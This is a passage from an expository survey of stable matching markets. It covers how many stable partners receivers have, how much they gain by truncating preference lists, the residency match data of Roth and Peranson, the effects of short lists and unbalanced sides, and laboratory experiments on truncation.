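A receiver can get at most n different offers, and at most about ln n of them will be better than every offer before them. Those that come before the first stable matching do not count as separate stable partners, but there are only about ln ln n of them, because she has had only about ln n offers by then. That number is negligible next to ln n in a very large market. Knuth and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a receiver has between about ½ ln n and ln n stable partners.

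The factor of one half came from their method. They again let the proposers forget whom they had asked, which is a good approximation only while repeated offers are rare. They could justify it for somewhat fewer than n^1.5 offers in total, or √n per receiver, which produces the factor because the logarithm of √n is ½ ln n. Pittel's 1992 paper removed this factor by showing that the number of stable partners approximately follows a normal distribution with mean and variance both close to ln n. Gimbert and colleagues later gave a bound of 1 + ln n on the average, which holds for markets of any size and equals 7.9 when n is 1,000.

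In a market of realistic size, a receiver has fewer stable partners on average than ln n. Kupfer proved that a receiver who refuses everyone gets about n/ln n offers in total. With 1,000 people on each side, this is about 145 offers, of which about 7 come before the first stable matching. Summing the chances that each offer from the eighth to the 145th is a record, and adding one for the first stable partner, gives about four stable partners, compared with seven from ln n. For a million people on each side, the same calculation gives nine or ten instead of fourteen.

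The number of offers also explains the gap between a receiver's best and worst stable partners. Her worst stable partner is the best of about 7 random offers, while her best stable partner is the best of about 145. The expected rank of the best of 145 is 1,001/146, or about 7, which agrees with the result when the receivers propose.

### How many receivers could gain

A receiver cannot gain from a false list if she has only one stable partner. This happens when the best offer she could ever get comes before the first stable matching is reached. Her best offer is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence. In a market of 1,000, the chance that it is one of the first 7 of 145 offers is about 5 per cent. In general the chance is about (ln n)²/n, so about (ln n)² receivers have a single stable partner, or about 48 out of 1,000 and 190 out of a million. Pittel reports the same figure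 from a proof with Shepp and Veklerov.

Nearly every receiver in a large market with uniform preferences could therefore gain by truncating her list. The average gain would be about 138 places in a market of 1,000 and about 72,400 in a market of a million, and all the receivers could make these gains at once. Wang calls this a substantial incentive for strategic behaviour.

The result depends on participants being allowed to declare others unacceptable. By the (ln n)² formula, about 92 per cent of receivers in a market of 500 could gain by truncating their lists. In Teo and colleagues' simulations, where full lists were compulsory, about 6 per cent could gain by misreporting.

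Receivers in these markets do fairly well even when they report truthfully. In a market of 1,000, a typical receiver's partner ranks 145th, in the top 15 per cent of the receiver's list, while a random partner would rank about 500th on average. The most successful truncation moves a typical receiver from the top 15 per cent to the top 1 per cent.

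## Why the residency match showed almost no gap, 1999 to 2025

With uniform preferences, full lists and 20,000 people on each side, the average welfare gap would be about 2,000 places, and more than 99 per cent of receivers could gain by truncating their lists. Roth and Peranson (1999) found almost no gap in the first large study of real lists, *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*. They examined the National Resident Matching Program, a clearinghouse that fills about 20,000 hospital training posts for new doctors each year.

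Applicants and training programmes interview each other and then submit ranked lists to a clearinghouse. In the mid-1990s student groups argued that the clearinghouse favoured the programmes, and medical schools reported that students were discussing how to game it. The existing procedure was mostly deferred acceptance with the programmes proposing, although applicants made the offers in some later steps. In 1995 the clearinghouse's board commissioned a new procedure in which applicants propose, and a comparison of it with the existing one.

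### What the submitted lists showed

Roth and Peranson ran both procedures on the lists from five years:

| Year | Applicants | Got a different result | Did better when applicants proposed | Could gain by truncating, old procedure (upper limit) | Could gain by truncating, new procedure (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 20,071 | 20 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 1993 | 20,916 | 16 | 16 | 22 | 0 |
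| 1994 | 22,353 | 20 | 11 | 13 | 2 |
| 1995 | 22,937 | 14 | 14 | 16 | 2 |
| 1996 | 24,749 | 21 | 12 | 11 | 9 |

The choice of procedure affected about one applicant in a thousand. In 1993 the 16 affected applicants moved up by 26 places in total, or about 0.001 places per applicant in the market. No applicant in any of the five years moved by more than nine places. Between 15 and 23 programmes a year also got different results, and for one of them the difference was 191 places.

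Roth and Peranson caution that the stakes can be large for each affected applicant even when few are affected, since an applicant's first and second choices may be in Seattle and Miami. This argument helped persuade the board, which unanimously adopted the applicant-proposing procedure. The clearinghouse first used it in March 1998.

To find out who could gain by truncating their list, Roth and Peranson removed from every applicant's list the post they had received and everything ranked below it, then ran the procedure again. They restored the lists of applicants who had not improved and reran the procedure, repeating both steps until the number who improved stopped falling. The final number is an upper limit, because some of those applicants may have benefited from someone else's truncation. Under the old procedure, the limit is close to the number who did better when applicants proposed,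 as the theory of simple markets predicts.

However, the match differs from a simple market because about 4 per cent of applicants apply as couples who want posts near each other, and 8 to 12 per cent need a first-year post to go with a second-year one. With such links, a stable matching may not exist, and there may be none that is best for all applicants. This is why a few applicants did worse when applicants proposed, and the last column is not always zero. Roth and Peranson found a stable matching in every run, and changing the order in which the new procedure handled participants altered the results of at most 12 applicants.

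The separate match for thoracic surgeons has no couples or linked posts, so the theorems apply to it exactly. It had between 127 and 200 applicants a year. In three of the five years studied, it had only one stable matching. In each of the other years, two applicants had more than one stable partner, and the same two could have gained by truncating their preference lists.

Programmes with several places can gain from a false report even when the welfare gap is zero, so Roth and Peranson tested them separately. Under the new procedure, at most 36 of about 3,700 programmes could gain by truncating in any year, and at most 32 by understating how many places they had.

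### How short lists stop a rejection chain

Roth and Peranson gave two explanations for the small gap. One was that applicants tend to agree about which programmes are best, and programmes about which applicants are best. The other was that lists are short because nobody can interview everywhere. They tested the second explanation alone by simulating markets with uncorrelated preferences and one place per programme. With full lists, 1,000 applicants and 1,000 programmes, more than 90 per cent of applicants had different partners in the two extreme stable matchings. The share fell below 0.1 per cent when applicants listed only 15 programmes and each side had more than 10,000 members. Short lists alone can therefore produce a gap as small as the one in the real data.

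Immorlica and Mahdian proved in *Marriage, Honesty, and Stability* (2005) that the share tends to zero, which Roth and Peranson had not proved. In their model, each proposer lists k receivers, where k stays fixed as the market grows, and the receivers may rank the proposers in any way.

The proof follows a rejection chain like the one in *Stable Husbands*. The chain starts when a receiver, w, rejects her partner in the proposer-optimal matching. It can return to w many times when lists are full and the two sides are equal in size. When lists are short, some receivers are single. A single receiver accepts any proposer who approaches her and displaces nobody, so the chain ends. It also ends if a proposer reaches the bottom of his short list. In either case, w gets no further offer, so the partner she rejected was her best stable partner.

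A receiver can therefore have a second stable partner only if the chain returns to her before it reaches an unmatched receiver. If there are X unmatched receivers and all receivers are equally popular, the probability of this is at most 1/(X + 1). When proposers list five names each, a receiver is on nobody's list with probability about e⁻⁵, or 0.7 per cent. A market of 10,000 then has at least about 67 unmatched receivers, so the probability is at most about 1 in 68. A market twice as large has twice as many unmatched receivers, which halves the probability for each receiver. The expected number of receivers with several stable partners therefore stays below a fixed limit, however large the market becomes.

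Immorlica and Mahdian put that limit at e^(k+1) + k². This is about 430 receivers for lists of five names, but about 8.9 million for lists of 15, which is too high to constrain a market the size of the residency match. The limit is so high because the proof counts only receivers whom nobody lists. Many others stay single because the proposers who list them find partners higher up. Kanoria, Min and Qian (2020), in *Which Random Matching Markets Exhibit a Stark Effect of Competition?*, estimated the total number of single receivers at about n·e^(−√k). In a market of 20,000 with lists of 15, this gives about 400, so a chain has at most about a 0.25 per cent chance of returning to its starting point before it reaches a single receiver, which is much closer to the simulations.

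The real match also had many places where a chain could end. In 1995, 3,670 of the 22,830 posts stayed empty and about 4,800 applicants got no post. Some of the empty posts may have been unpopular, and so less likely to end a chain. Immorlica and Mahdian allowed for this by letting receivers differ in popularity. For each receiver w, they counted only the single receivers at least as popular as w, and showed that there are enough of these for most receivers.

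Kojima and Pathak (2009), in *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets*, extended the result to markets where schools or employers have several places. They proved that, under regularity conditions, the share of participants who could gain from a false report when everyone else is honest tends to zero as the market grows.

In *Approximate Strategy-Proofness in Large, Two-Sided Matching Markets*, a student paper at Harvard, Ankile, Krange and Yagi (2019) used simulations to count the receivers who could gain by misreporting. Each proposer listed 10, 15, 20 or 40 receivers, with weak, moderate or strong agreement about who was desirable, and each receiver ranked the proposers who listed her. The researchers then cut each receiver's list at every possible point and checked whether any cut got her a better partner.

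The share of receivers who could gain fell fastest as the market grew from 10 to 100 people on each side. With strong agreement, it fell from about 16 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Longer lists raised the share at a given market size. Stronger agreement lowered it, according to the paper's discussion, although one chart's caption gives the opposite direction. The paper tested markets of up to 1,000 for only one combination, lists of 20 with moderate agreement, and assumed that the others would behave the same way. It did not measure how much each receiver could gain.

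### One extra participant

Short lists close the gap by leaving some people single. The gap also closes with full lists if the two sides differ in size, because someone on the larger side must then stay single. Ashlagi and colleagues proved that, under uniform preferences, one extra member on either side is enough to leave nearly everyone with only one stable partner, with high probability. The smaller (*short*) side gets an average rank of about ln n in every stable matching, and the larger (*long*) side gets about n/ln n, whichever side proposes.

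They also simulated markets with 1,000 proposers and a varying number of receivers:

| Receivers | Proposers' average rank, best stable matching | Proposers' average rank, worst stable matching | Proposers' welfare gap | Proposers with several stable partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 203.8 | 207.5 | 3.7 | 1.9% |
| 999 | 136.2 | 155.1 | 18.9 | 12.3% |
| 1,000 | 7.4 | 137.3 | 129.9 | 94.5% |
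| 1,001 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 12.2% |
| 1,010 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 2.0% |

Removing one receiver from the balanced market worsens the proposers' best average rank from 7 to 136. Adding one instead improves their worst average rank from 137 to 7. A larger surplus increases the short side's advantage. If the long side is 5 per cent larger, the short side gets about its third choice on average, while the long side does only about twice as well as with random partners.

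The remaining gap is one place on the short side and 19 places on the long side. Only about 12 per cent of the long side have several stable partners, so the average gap among those people is about 150 places, compared with about 140 in the balanced market. The extra participant therefore makes opportunities to gain much rarer, but the people on the long side who still have one can gain as much as before.

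The long side's gap in ranks also grows with the market, from 3 places with 100 people on the long side to 19 with 1,000 and 63 with 5,000. Over the same range, the ratio of the worst average rank to the best falls from 1.16 to 1.11. The theorem concerns this ratio and the share of people with several stable partners, so the gap in ranks can grow without contradicting it. With one extra person, that share falls slowly, from about 15 per cent in a market of 100 to 12 per cent in a market of 1,000 and 6.6 per cent in a market of a million.

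### Why one person has such an effect

Suppose there is one more receiver than proposers. By McVitie and Wilson's theorem, the same receiver, z, is single in every stable matching. Each of these matchings is still stable if z is removed, which leaves a balanced market. But a stable matching of the balanced market stays stable after z joins only if every proposer prefers his partner to her. If proposers rank their partners R-th on average and z's place on each list is random, the probability of this is about e^(−R). That is about 1 in 1,100 when R is 7, about 1 in 1.2 million when R is 14, and negligible when R is 145. The matchings that stay stable are therefore almost always close to the best one for the proposers.

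Ashlagi and colleagues compare this with a market for identical goods. If 100 sellers face 100 buyers, many prices are possible, but with 101 sellers the price falls to the lowest that any seller will accept, because every buyer could turn to the seller who is left over. In a matching market, only a few proposers like the unmatched receiver, z, enough to turn to her. Those few must get partners they like at least as much as z, which leaves some other receivers with worse partners. These receivers become alternatives for more proposers, and the effect spreads through the market.

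Their proof traces this spread with rejection chains. A chain is more likely to end with the one unmatched receiver among the 1,001 than to return to the receiver who started it. An offer has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching each of them, but the unmatched receiver accepts anyone, while the other accepts only someone better than everyone who has approached her before. The first chain that ends with the unmatched receiver is long. After removing its loops, Ashlagi and colleagues are left with about √n receivers who already have their best stable partners. Any later chain in which one of them accepts an offer must also end without returning to the receiver who started it. These chains add more receivers to the group, which soon includes almost everyone.

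In this proof the short side makes the offers, and the result for the long side follows indirectly. *A Direct Proof of the Short-Side Advantage in Random Matching Markets* (Mauras, Prałat and Vetta, 2025) instead has the long side propose, with n + 1 doctors applying to n hospitals. One doctor must remain unmatched, so the procedure cannot stop until some doctor has applied to every hospital without success.

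For a doctor to be rejected by every hospital, doctors must send a very large number of applications. With high probability, every doctor is among the top 18 ln n names on the lists of at least 9 ln n hospitals. Those hospitals reject him only if they have someone better, and a hospital is unlikely to have such a doctor until it has received on the order of n/ln n applications. Many of the hospitals that rank him this highly must therefore have received that many applications. Because applications go to random hospitals, this cannot happen unless doctors send on the order of n²/ln n applications in total. The average doctor has then gone about n/ln n places down his list. A typical hospital has the best of roughly n/ln n applicants, whose rank on its list is of order ln n.

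The balanced market needs only about n ln n applications. The direct proof shows how the ranks grow but does not give useful numbers for any real market, because one of its constants is 100e²⁰⁰.

### List length and imbalance together

Real markets have both short lists and unequal sides, and the short-side advantage depends on how long the lists are. Kanoria and colleagues modeled a market in which each proposer lists d random receivers. They proved that if d is well below (ln n)² and the sides are nearly equal in size, both sides get an average rank of about √d, whichever side is larger. If d is well above (ln n)², the short side's average rank is about ln n and the long side's is about d/ln n.

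A rough calculation shows where √d comes from. Let R be the average rank proposers give their partners. Proposers make about R offers each, so receivers also get about R offers on average, and a receiver gets none with probability about e^(−R). Each offer succeeds with probability about 1/R, so all d offers on a proposer's list fail with probability about e^(−d/R). If the two sides are nearly equal in size, nearly equal numbers stay single on each, so R is about d/R, and therefore about √d. A receiver's partner is the best of about √d offers from the d people who list her, so his rank on her list is also about √d.

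When lists are full, the unluckiest proposer gets a partner whose rank is on the order of the threshold, (ln n)². This threshold is 48 names in a market of 1,000 and 132 in a market of 100,000. Kanoria and colleagues put the average list in the residency match at about 11 names, far below the threshold of 106 for a market of 30,000. In their simulations of such markets, the two extreme stable matchings nearly coincided, but they did not prove this.

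They also used data from a large American city, where nearly 75,000 pupils applied for 73,000 high-school places, to test the effect of competition. When they removed or duplicated up to 20,000 pupils at random, the share who got their first choice changed only gradually. The same happened when they replaced the real preferences with random ones, keeping only the list lengths and each school's popularity. Correlation is therefore not needed to explain why a small imbalance has little effect in this market.

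Potukuchi and Singh (2024), in *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets with Partial Preferences*, determined how long preference lists must be for everyone on the short side to find a partner. With n people on each side, the threshold is exactly (ln n)² in the limit of large markets. With k extra people on one side, it is close to ln n × ln((n + k)/(k + 1)). When n is 1,000, ten extra people lower the threshold from 48 names to 31, and a hundred lower it to about 16.

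Potukuchi and Singh conjecture that an imbalance starts to matter once it exceeds about n·e^(−√d), which is roughly the number who would go unmatched on each side even if the sides were balanced. For the 1995 residency match, with lists of 11, that threshold would be about 800. The clearinghouse received 22,937 applicants' lists for 22,830 posts, a difference of 107. Short lists are therefore a more likely reason for the missing gap than the slight surplus of applicants.

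### Whether the submitted lists were honest

All of Roth and Peranson's counts treat the submitted lists as true preferences. If participants had already truncated their lists, the gap could look small when the true gap was wide. In Gale and Shapley's three-by-three example, if each receiver lists only her first choice, the submitted lists have just one stable matching. An observer would then measure a gap of zero, although the true gap is two places for everyone. Immorlica and Mahdian show that this can happen in equilibrium in any market, because only one stable matching remains if every receiver with several stable partners truncates her list just below the best one.

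Roth and Peranson answered this objection with simulations in which they knew the true preferences. Lists of 15 names still gave a gap as small as the one in the data, so strategic behaviour is not needed to explain the result. It is also an unlikely explanation, because nearly everyone with several stable partners would have had to cut their list in the right place without seeing anyone else's list.

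The reply depends on the lists being short for reasons other than strategy. Interviews are costly, applicants and programmes rarely list anyone they have not interviewed, and the clearinghouse charges applicants extra for listing more than 15 programmes. But applicants may choose their interviews strategically. Kanoria and colleagues cite research suggesting that people leave out options they like but consider out of reach. Ashlagi and colleagues argue that if short lists leave many people unmatched who would rather be matched, those people are listing too few options. The gap could therefore be wider among all the posts that applicants would accept than among those they listed.

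Some evidence does not depend on submitted lists, which participants could misreport. Ashlagi and colleagues cite studies that found a single stable matching in online dating and in the Indian marriage market, neither of which uses a clearinghouse. In 2017 they knew of no real market with a large set of stable matchings, although Mauras and colleagues cite later work in which local structure in a market keeps the set larger.

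## Gains in utility and under uncertainty, 1999 to 2025

The welfare gap is the number of places on her own preference list that a receiver can gain if she knows every other list. Few participants know anyone else's list, and most care less about places than about how much better one partner is than another. From 1999, economists asked how much of the gap a poorly informed receiver can capture and what that gain is worth to her.

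### Why an uninformed receiver should not reorder her list

Roth and Rothblum (1999), in *Truncation Strategies in Matching Markets*, studied workers who know little about the preferences of firms and other workers. They proved that such a worker gains nothing by reversing the order of two acceptable firms, but may gain by truncating their preference list.

The theorem applies to a receiver who has symmetric beliefs about the proposers. If any two proposers exchanged preference lists and also exchanged positions on every other receiver's list, she would consider the new situation exactly as likely as the old one. Under this condition, some truncation of her true list is at least as good for her as any other report, for every utility function consistent with her preference order. The full list counts as a truncation that removes nobody. She may still know something about the market, for instance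 that all the proposers prefer her to a certain rival, as long as it does not help her tell the proposers apart.

Suppose that if she reports honestly, she gets her third choice with probability 20 per cent and her fourth with probability 10 per cent. If she swaps these two in her report, then by symmetry she gets her third choice with probability 10 per cent and her fourth with probability 20 per cent, while all the other probabilities stay the same, so she is worse off. The swap can never help, because moving a proposer up her list never lowers her chance of getting him.

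In the three-person market used earlier for the impossibility theorem, w1 gained by swapping m1 and m3, but she knew that m1 would displace m2, her first choice, if she rejected him. If m1 and m3 had been in each other's positions, she would have got m2 by being honest and m3, her last choice, by making the same swap. This argument does not apply to truncation, because a woman who truncates does not favour one proposer over another when she cannot tell them apart. She gives up some proposers for the chance of a better one, at the risk of being single.

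### Choosing where to cut

If a receiver lists only her top k choices, deferred acceptance gives her the worst of her stable partners among those k, or leaves her single if none of the k is a stable partner. Shortening the list has no effect if her worst stable partner is still on it.

Coles and Shorrer (2013), in *Optimal Truncation in Matching Markets*, illustrate the choice with two people on each side and uniform preferences. A receiver values her first choice at 10, her second at 1 and being single at 0. She knows only her own list, and everyone else is honest:

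| Situation | Probability | Value if she lists both | Value if she lists only her first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stable matching, with her first choice | 5/8 | 10 | 10 |
| One stable matching, with her second choice | 2/8 | 1 | 0 |
| Two stable matchings | 1/8 | 1 | 10 |
| Expected value | | 6.625 | 7.5 |

Truncation gains her 9 in one case out of eight and loses her 1 in two cases out of eight, so it raises her expected utility. If her second choice were worth 5 instead, she would gain 5 in one case and lose 5 in two, and her expected utility would be 8.125 from honesty and 7.5 from truncation. She breaks even when her second choice is worth a third of her first, so she cannot decide whether to truncate from her ranking alone.

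In larger markets, the same symmetry determines how much a woman gains from a successful truncation. Coles and Shorrer proved that if keeping only her top k names improves her result, her new partner is equally likely to be any of the k. Rejecting her old partner starts a chain of offers that ends with the first offer from someone on her shortened list, and she has no reason to expect it from one of them rather than another. Her new partner's average rank is therefore (k + 1)/2. A shorter list gives her a better partner on average if the truncation succeeds, but it also raises her risk of being single, which eventually outweighs the gain.

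### The best cut in a large market

Coles and Shorrer's main theorem is that when preferences are uniform and everyone else is honest, the share of her list that a receiver should remove tends to 100 per cent as the market grows. They assume that her utility falls by the same amount with each place on her list, and that being single counts as one place below her last choice. The result also holds if her utility falls faster near the top of the list.

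The proof considers a receiver who keeps 7(ln n)² names on her list. By Pittel's results, she has at most about a 1/n chance of having no stable partner among them. She loses about n places if she ends up single, so this risk lowers her average outcome by only about one place. In a market of a million, she would keep 1,336 names and gain at least about 62,000 places on average.

Removing a fixed share of the list gains much less. A receiver who gets about ln n random offers will usually have one from the top half of her list, so cutting the bottom half rarely affects the result. In Coles and Shorrer's simulations with 1,000 people on each side, a receiver who kept her top 500 names got an average rank of about 126, counting being single as rank 1,001. That is only about ten places better than the average for honest receivers in Ashlagi and colleagues' simulations.

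Her expected rank is lowest when she lists roughly ln n × ln(2n/ln n) names. Her best stable partner has an average rank of about ln n, and the chance that he is below place k is about e^(−k/ln n), so a list of k names gives her an expected rank of about k/2 + n·e^(−k/ln n). For n = 1,000, she should keep about 39 names, which gives her about a 0.35 per cent chance of being single and an expected rank of about 23, compared with 145 if she reports honestly and 7 if she cuts her list with perfect information.

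Keeping too few names hurts her much more than keeping too many. If she keeps 100 names, her expected rank is still about 50. If she keeps only 10, she has a 23 per cent chance of being single, and her expected rank is about 240, which is worse than if she had been honest. The best length depends only weakly on how much she dislikes being single. If being single were ten times as bad for her, the best list would grow only from about 39 names to about 55.

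### When other receivers truncate too

A receiver has less reason to truncate if her rivals do. Their rejections bring her more offers, so she already has a good partner and more to lose. In the market of two, once one receiver lists only her first choice, the other does best by reporting honestly. The honest receiver can expect 7.75, compared with 7.5 for the one who truncates.

Coles and Shorrer simulated a market with 30 people on each side and found an equilibrium in which every receiver truncates her preference list to her top 14 names. In equilibrium, no receiver can do better by changing only her own list length. When the other receivers truncate this way, each receiver gains little from truncating rather than being honest, but all receivers do better than if everyone were honest. The proposers do worse, and some people may end up single.

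Coles and Shorrer show that a receiver who knows nothing about the other lists can safely remove most of the names from her own, and they suggest that some short lists in real markets may be strategic rather than honest. But by the formula above, the best length in a market of 20,000 is about 82 names, and a receiver should keep more if her rivals truncate. With uniform preferences, strategy alone would therefore not produce lists of 15 names.

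### Risk aversion and agreement

Coles and Shorrer also proved that a more risk-averse receiver should truncate less, whatever she believes about the other lists. Removing one more name matters only if she would have been matched with that person, in which case she gives him up for a gamble between someone she prefers and nobody. A receiver who declines this gamble would also decline it if she were more risk-averse. In the market of two, raising the value of the second choice from 1 to 5 also makes her truncate less, because she has more to lose if she ends up unmatched.

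An organizer who wants as many matches as possible might therefore let the less risk-averse side make the offers, since only the receivers have a reason to truncate.

Agreement among receivers also makes truncation less attractive. Coles and Shorrer considered a receiver who thinks that, with some probability, all the other receivers rank the proposers the same way she does. If they do, there is only one stable matching, so truncation cannot help her and may leave her single. The more likely she thinks this is, the longer her list should be.

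In simulations of partial agreement with 100 people on each side, each receiver scored each proposer by a weighted average of a common value and a private one, while the proposers' preferences stayed uniform. As the weight on the common value rose, the receiver's best list became longer. Her average partner also became worse, because she competed with the other receivers for the same people.

### What the gain is worth in utility

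The results so far mostly measure utility by rank. Lee (2017), in *Incentive Compatibility of Large Centralized Matching Markets*, instead gives participants random utilities and derives their preference lists from them. The value of a partner has a common part, on which everyone on a side agrees, and a private part, which varies independently across participants. The utility distributions have bounded support, so no partner can be worth more than a fixed maximum.

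Lee proved that in a large market most participants are nearly indifferent between all their stable partners. An earlier version of the paper gives the precise statement. For any fixed difference in utility, however small, the expected share of participants whose stable partners all lie within that difference of each other tends to one as the market grows. Most people may still have several stable partners, and a shrinking minority may have a large gap. Because the gap caps the gain from misreporting, most participants have little reason to misreport when the others are honest. Lee extends the result to institutions with several places, provided that they misreport by truncation.

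A rough argument shows why the private part leaves so little room for gain. Consider a large group of proposers and receivers with similar common values. Suppose many on both sides have partners whose private value to them is well below the maximum. Among so many possible pairs, some proposer and receiver would almost certainly have private values for each other close to the maximum, and they would block the matching. So in any stable matching, most people must have partners whose private value to them is near the maximum.

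Lee's theorem seems to conflict with Coles and Shorrer's, but they answer different questions. One concerns how much a participant can gain, and the other where she should cut her list to gain it. The rough formula shows how both can hold under uniform preferences. In this table, a partner of rank r is worth n + 1 − r, and being single is worth nothing:

| People on each side | Names to keep | Share of list removed | Average gain in places | Gain as a share of the honest payoff |
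|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39 | 96% | 121 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 164 | 99.98% | 72,300 | 7.8% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 381 | 99.99996% | 48.3 million | 5.1% |

The gain, measured in places on the receiver's preference list, grows without limit but tends to zero as a share of the payoff from honest reporting, as Coles and Shorrer point out. The best truncation still removes nearly the whole list, because even a small gain makes truncating worthwhile if the risk is smaller. In their simulations with 10,000 people on each side, the best truncation raised a receiver's payoff by roughly 10 per cent.

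The gain shrinks slowly as the market grows, so Lee's limit can be a poor approximation for a market of realistic size. If values are purely private and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the utility gap is about the same as the percentile gap, or about 0.14 in a market of 1,000 and 0.07 in a market of a million. Whether participants would ignore a gain of that size depends on the stakes.

The limit on utility matters even more. If private values instead follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, a few partners are worth far more than the rest, and the partner ranked r is worth about ln(n/r). The average difference in value between a receiver's best and worst stable partners is about ln n − 2 ln ln n, or about 3.0 in a market of 1,000 and 8.6 in a market of a million. The utility gap now grows with the market, although the preference lists are still uniform and the percentile gap still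 shrinks. Coles and Shorrer note that their model, unlike Lee's, allows unbounded utilities.

### Whether a false report can be safe

Even a good truncation carries some risk. Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, ask how many other lists a participant must know before she can misreport without risk. They call a misreport *safe* if it never gives her a worse result than honesty, whatever the unknown lists are, and *profitable* if it gives her a better result in at least one case.

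Under deferred acceptance, a receiver who doesn't know anyone else's preference list cannot misreport safely. If she removes an acceptable proposer from her list, he may be the only one who proposes to her, and she will be left unmatched. If she reverses the order of two proposers, they may be the only ones who propose to her, and she will reject the one she prefers.

Knowing three other lists can be enough. Suppose w1 prefers m1 to m2 and everyone else, and knows the following:

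| Participant | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| m1 | w2 | w1 |
| m2 | w1 | w2 |
| w2 | m2 | m1 |

If w1 is honest, m1 stays with w2 and m2 stays with w1, because no other proposer can displace either of them. If w1 lists only m1, she rejects m2. He then proposes to w2, who drops m1 for him, and m1 proposes to w1. So w1 gets her first choice instead of her second, whatever the other lists contain.

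Where participants must submit full lists, Hartman and colleagues found an example in which knowing five other lists is enough for a safe and profitable reordering. They conjecture that three and five are the smallest possible numbers, but have proved only that at least one list is necessary. Neither number grows with the market. By contrast, a bidder in an auction whose winner pays a weighted average of the two highest bids must know all the other bids. It is an open question whether any stable matching procedure requires knowledge that grows in proportion to the market.

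These numbers describe the best case for a receiver who misreports. Three lists are enough only if they fit together in the right way, and most sets of three do not. In a market of 1,000 with uniform preferences, a given receiver has about a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of being in exactly the situation shown in the table. A receiver who will accept no risk will therefore rarely find an opportunity this way, while one who accepts a 0.35 per cent risk of being single can expect to gain about 120 places.

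### Whether people truncate when it pays

In *Truncation strategies in two-sided matching markets*, Castillo and Dianat (2016) tested whether receivers use these opportunities. In their experiment, 92 students played ten rounds as receivers in markets with four people on each side. A computer played the proposers and always reported their true preferences. The students could see everyone's preferences and chose only how many names to keep on their own lists. Matching with a first choice paid $20, a second $15, a third $10 and a fourth $5, while staying single paid nothing. Each student received the payoff from one random round, plus $5 for taking part.

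The design removed most of the difficulties a real participant would face. As long as no other receiver reordered her list, a student could get at least her best stable partner by cutting her own list just below him. The only risk was misjudging who he was and cutting too much.

Of the 920 lists that students submitted, 56 per cent were the full true list, and 25 of the 92 students were honest in every round. Only 27 per cent of lists ended at the best stable partner, including a few full lists from students whose only stable partner was their last choice. Random choice would have produced almost as many, 25 per cent. But students cut their lists too short only 3 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for random choice.

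Students truncated more often when they could gain more, but truncation also tended to be less risky in those cases. When Castillo and Dianat separated the two effects, the size of the possible gain made no significant difference, but risk did. The probability that a student truncated fell by 11 percentage points for each place lower that her best stable partner stood on her list. It rose by about 3 points with each round of experience. If people respond to risk but not to the size of the gain, closing the welfare gap may not be enough to make them report truthfully.

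The receivers as a group still did fairly well. Of the 230 markets, 24 per cent had several stable matchings and ended at the receiver-optimal one, while 21 per cent had several and ended at the proposer-optimal one. On average, the results were closer to the receivers' best matching than to their worst. One student's truncation could also bring the others better partners, so the group could do well without most students truncating well.

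*Clearinghouses for two-sided matching* (Echenique, Wilson and Yariv, 2016) reports another experiment, in which receivers rarely truncated their preference lists. Only 48 per cent of the outcomes were stable, and a large majority of these were receiver-optimal. Castillo and Dianat cite this experiment as evidence that proposers also misunderstand their incentives. An outcome that favours the receivers therefore does not prove that they misreported.

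The amounts at stake can change behaviour even when preference orders stay the same. In a later experiment reported in *Strategic uncertainty and equilibrium selection in stable matching mechanisms*, Castillo and Dianat (2021) kept the students' preference orders fixed and varied what each partner was worth. Students truncated more often when truncation was the better bet for someone unsure what the others would do, and were honest more often when honesty was the better bet. Truncation became more common in later rounds under both sets of payoffs.

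Surveys of the residency match give some evidence from outside the laboratory. In 2013, 29 per cent of final-year students at American medical schools and 53 per cent of independent applicants reported that they had not ranked every programme they were willing to attend. Applicants are the proposers in this match, so they could not gain by leaving programmes out, but programmes, as receivers, could sometimes gain by leaving out applicants. In 2014 programmes interviewed 96 applicants on average and ranked 77, but they may have preferred an empty post to some of those they did not rank.

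## Limits on the gap when one side largely agrees, 2014 to 2021

Short lists and unequal sides can each close the welfare gap even if nobody agrees about who is desirable. Roth and Peranson's other explanation for the tiny gap in the residency match was that programmes tend to agree about applicants, and applicants about programmes, but they did not test this separately. Later work proved how much agreement is needed on one side and how far it narrows the gap.

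Full agreement on one side removes the gap. Suppose every receiver ranks the proposers in the order m1, m2, m3 and so on. In any stable matching, m1 must be matched with his first choice, because she also ranks him first and the two would otherwise block. By the same reasoning, m2 must be matched with his favourite among the remaining receivers, and so on down the order. There is therefore only one stable matching, whatever the proposers' lists contain, and no single receiver can gain by misreporting.

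Small disagreements can restore the gap. In a market of two, suppose m1 prefers w1 and m2 prefers w2, while w1 prefers m2 and w2 prefers m1. Both matchings are stable, although the receivers disagree only about the order of one adjacent pair. In a large market, the effect of many such disagreements depends on whether they stay local or combine.

### Displacement

Holzman and Samet measured disagreement by *displacement* in *Matching of Like Rank and the Size of the Core in the Marriage Problem* (2014). A proposer's displacement is the difference between the highest and lowest positions that receivers give him. If their rankings of him range from fourth to ninth, his displacement is 5. The same definition applies to receivers. Holzman and Samet's results involve no probability and hold for any set of lists.

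An earlier theorem bounds the receivers' welfare gap by the largest displacement of any proposer. Mauras (2021), in *Analysis of Random Models for Stable Matchings*, points out that the proof only rearranges a sum. The receivers' total gap is the sum of the ranks they give their worst stable partners, minus the sum of the ranks they give their best ones. Each matched proposer contributes one rank to each sum, possibly from different receivers, and the two ranks differ by at most his displacement. The average gap is therefore no larger than the average displacement, whatever the proposers' preferences are.

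In Gale and Shapley's three-by-three example, each proposer is first on one receiver's list, second on another's and third on the remaining one's. His displacement is 2 and so is the gap, which is the most the bound allows.

The bound limits the average but not each person's gap. In the following market, no receiver departs from the order m1, m2, m3, m4 by more than one swap of neighbours:

| Receiver | List, best first | Proposer | First two choices |
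|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | m2, m1, m3, m4 | m1 | w1, w4 |
| w2 | m1, m3, m2, m4 | m2 | w2, w1 |
| w3 | m1, m2, m4, m3 | m3 | w3, w2 |
| w4 | m1, m2, m3, m4 | m4 | w4, w3 |

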